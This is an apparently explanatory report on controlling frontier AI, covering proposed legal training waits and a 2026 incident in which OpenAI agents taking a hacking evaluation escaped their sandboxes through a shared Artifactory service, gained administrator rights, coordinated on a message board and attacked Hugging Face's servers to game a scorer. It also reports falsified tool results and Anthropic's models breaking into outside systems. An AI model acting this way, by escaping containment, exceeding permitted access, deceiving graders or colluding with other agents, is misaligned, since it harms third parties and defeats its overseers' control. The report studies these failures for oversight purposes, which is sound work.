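The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If each new model immediately starts work on its successor, people may have little time to study one model before the next exists. Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). If a developer produced a much stronger model every 120 days, the 14-day wait would cover about 12 per cent of the cycle and the legal wait 50 to 75 per cent.

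The investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests that 14 days is short. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and made its third visit on 15 and 16 August. A 14-day period would have ended before that visit, when the investigators got most of their transcripts. Studying a new model differs from reconstructing an attack, but both can raise questions that need new data.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. This shows that a developer can choose to delay training, at least briefly, but a law would be needed to make an unwilling developer wait.

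The table shows what each control would add to the four layers.

| Control | Authority | Access | Capacity to act | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Rules for delaying a model, which the developer can change | Security rules for dangerous models | Containment, if the rules require it | Tests of dangerous skills |
| Staged release | Little | Control over who may use the model | A smaller withdrawal if something goes wrong | Evidence from limited use |
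| Monitor that can interrupt | None without a rule on who may pause | A stop control, which the agent must not be able to use | A way to end the runs it covers | Alerts |
| Embedded evaluators | None unless a law or contract adds it | Permission to inspect | None | An independent view |
| Amodei's proposed law | Power to block training and require a wait | Legally required access for evaluators | Prevention of a run before it starts | Risk assessments, audits and time to study |

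### Regulatory capture and other objections

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its established companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against Amodei's plan. If audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million pays 20 per cent. The larger company may therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

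Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted it would eventually cover much smaller ones. A fixed threshold does cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years.

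Lawmakers can limit this problem by adding a revenue threshold, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. But a threshold would not stop large companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that his worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

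These critics all distrust Anthropic but want different things. Sacks has said that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI is becoming a panic (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Karpf thinks the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. The charge of regulatory capture supports independent rules more than it supports having no rules, because any self-interest that makes Anthropic a poor author of the rules also makes it and its rivals poor judges of their own safety. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and says that Anthropic will advocate regulation regardless.

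Others think the plan is too weak. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research early and try to negotiate an international agreement.

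Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take and whether China would agree to slow down. An American waiting period would not settle either question, but it could give evaluators time to find a dangerous fault in a particular model. The plan also lacks allies in Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

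### From a note about a missing file to an attack

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and apart from other agents. The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, which agents could use to install software. During earlier training, agents had learned to leave each other notes there and to reach the internet through it.

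| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices some of this and the message board |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover the intrusion and take Artifactory offline |
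| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins to stop evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

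About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents tried to cheat by finding out from Hugging Face how the automatic scorer worked. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied private data and obtained credentials for other systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

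### Authority and shared access at OpenAI

OpenAI had undisputed legal authority to stop the runs because it owned the models, hosted the systems and had set the test. It was less clear who inside the company should give the order. On 27 June the on-call staff advised against a stop. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clearer rules on who can end a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI also had access, but from 26 June the agents had some of the same access. They used an ordinary credential to gain administrator rights over Artifactory and created new accounts. OpenAI revoked their credentials on 5 July. On 13 July agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to approve administrators, which let them make new credentials whenever they needed them. On 19 July agents based on a different model found that key among files left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator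 rights. They then gained full control of a research cluster, a group of connected servers.

OpenAI reports that its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Exclusive access is meant to prevent this problem. OpenAI still stopped the runs, so the models' access rights had not displaced its own.

### Stopping the runs and finding the copies

OpenAI could act quickly on individual services but was slower to act across the company. It took Artifactory offline within hours on 5 July. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test from running at all the next day.

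Finding every workload that used the research model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family. This was ten days after the first stops, even though every copy was on systems that OpenAI managed. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by test, agent or type of work.

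METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, but it does not know why. This contributed to a fall in activity against Hugging Face, but it is poor evidence of control because the cause is unknown.

### Warnings that did not reach the responders

OpenAI's main failure was in understanding. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff investigated an alert and identified the test and the improvised board. Yet on 5 July the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

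They therefore treated the outage as a security breach in a single service. They closed the known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board. These repairs were reasonable for that diagnosis, but the agents still tended to look for a way out, and they reached the internet again within a day of the evaluations resuming.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough on its own to prevent the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July. OpenAI needed to keep the evaluations off until it understood why agents were communicating, but the leaders in July lacked the information to justify doing so.

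The alert on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began and six days after it ended, too late to decide to stop it or to carry out that decision. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be a favourable test of those monitors, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

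The new procedure would have been quick enough to prevent much of the damage even if the first alert had come on 11 July. At 04:35 UTC, agents uploaded the file that began the intrusion. They had shared Hugging Face credentials by 05:04 and ran their first commands on the company's servers at 16:07. If staff had received an alert 30 minutes after the upload and paused the runs 30 minutes later, the credentials would already have leaked, but the pause would have come more than ten hours before the first commands.

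### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face interrupted the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. METR's reading of the transcripts supports Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems but had no authority or access to stop them at OpenAI, where they could have looked for another target. OpenAI could have stopped them all but did not know what they were doing, so no organisation had all four layers of control during this period.

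On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

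When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial AI models refused its requests for help, presumably because an account of an attack looks much like preparation for one. It instead used an open-weight model that it could run itself. The safeguards that hindered its investigation had not applied to the attacking agents. METR's investigators had the same problem until OpenAI turned off the cybersecurity filters for them, which METR calls crucial to its work. Developers could reduce the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance, but someone would have to decide whom to trust and prevent attackers from getting the same access.

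Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.

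| The investigators could examine | They could not examine |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning | The main model's behaviour in new tests, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, though they could request datasets |
| Events from 7 to 13 July in detail | Training in May and June, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
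| Nine researchers' impressions, in interviews | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs were adequate |

OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it has indicated every important redaction. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and emphasis, but it stands by its conclusions.

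The investigators had much better evidence after the third visit. They had begun with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search added most of the other transcripts in the final set. Many transcripts have gaps, but METR believes the set captures just over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted agents' own views of their actions. They saw no specific case of the model lying but cannot rule it out. Their account is most reliable where they could check it against original messages, and less reliable on the motives of hundreds of agents.

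OpenAI writes that none of the attempts to falsify tool use that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool results in about 7 per cent of its transcripts. The false results were small tests and easy to spot, and the two statements may concern different runs. But overseers who use such transcripts as evidence need a separate record that agents cannot alter.

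OpenAI was cooperative by the standards of a voluntary investigation. But because of the investigation's limits, outsiders could not assess why the late-May warning went unheeded or whether the repairs would work. The public depends on OpenAI's own account on both questions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching old transcripts for break-ins by Claude and found the first three of its four incidents that way. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's September assessment and the reports on OpenAI.

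| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| How they reached outside systems | They got around controls meant to isolate them | A configuration error had connected them to the internet |
| What their instructions said | Solve the task through one specified weakness | The setting was a simulation without internet access |
| How the company found out | A security alert, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence | A search of old transcripts in the first three cases |
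| Concealment | Many agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer | Anthropic found none |

OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. The behaviour of Anthropic's models was more excusable, although they discounted evidence that their targets were real.

Anthropic's detection was arguably worse. OpenAI's security tools eventually raised an alert while the agents were still running, whereas Anthropic learned of the break-ins only when it searched its records. The transcripts contained the evidence, but nobody had read them while stopping the activity could still have helped. Stored logs are useful for explaining an incident, but they provide control only if a person or a monitor reads them in time.

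### Neglected security or goals learned in training

One reading is that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security. Many workloads shared one credential, a supposedly isolated service provided a route to the internet, and the company ran a test of hacking ability without its monitors and several of its customer safeguards. Staff noticed warnings but did not pass them on. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

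The other interpretation focuses on what the models had learned. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating and attempts to probe computer systems. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour because agents still received credit when they found the answer by breaking a rule. Agents had also learned to collaborate when this was useful, and some continued to do so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

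The test gave agents many opportunities to show these habits. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to find and use the board.

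Most of the agents had already found the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The attack suggests that the agents were trying to satisfy a grader they had partly imagined, and it is hard to explain as a simple attempt to finish a task. It does not suggest that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or to survive. Some agents refused to take part, and one that had stopped because the action seemed unauthorised resumed when another agent wrote "GO".

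The evidence supports both readings. Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, while training explains why so many of them tried. OpenAI closed one route in early July, but the agents found another almost at once, so repairing known weaknesses was not enough.

Better behaviour alone would not have been enough. If every agent had been a hundred times less likely to attack, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. The true effect is uncertain because agents recruited one another, but one agent's discovery could be enough to help the rest. A developer therefore needs both training that does not reward cheating and a sandbox that contains the agents when that training fails.

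A weakness of the evidence about training is that it rests on OpenAI's own analysis, since METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Anthropic's incidents show that the problem is not limited to one company, but they fit either reading because they involved both a configuration error and reckless behaviour by the models.

### An incident before release

The UN scientific panel's brief points out that the incident happened before release. Many deployment controls take effect only when a model reaches customers. OpenAI's research model was never going to reach them, so staged release would not have helped, and most of OpenAI's customer safeguards were absent.

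Controls that begin during development are more useful. A "critical" threshold would have required stronger protection if OpenAI had recognised, before running the test, that the model might reach it. Monitoring during the evaluations would probably have raised an earlier alert. An embedded evaluator might have learned what the internal team saw in late May, but would have needed a way to warn someone who could stop the runs.

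OpenAI made some of these changes itself. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company says the work has been costly and has delayed its research. It chose that delay after an attack had already reached another company. Officials with the power to block risky training could impose a delay earlier, but only if someone told them what the agents had been doing in May.
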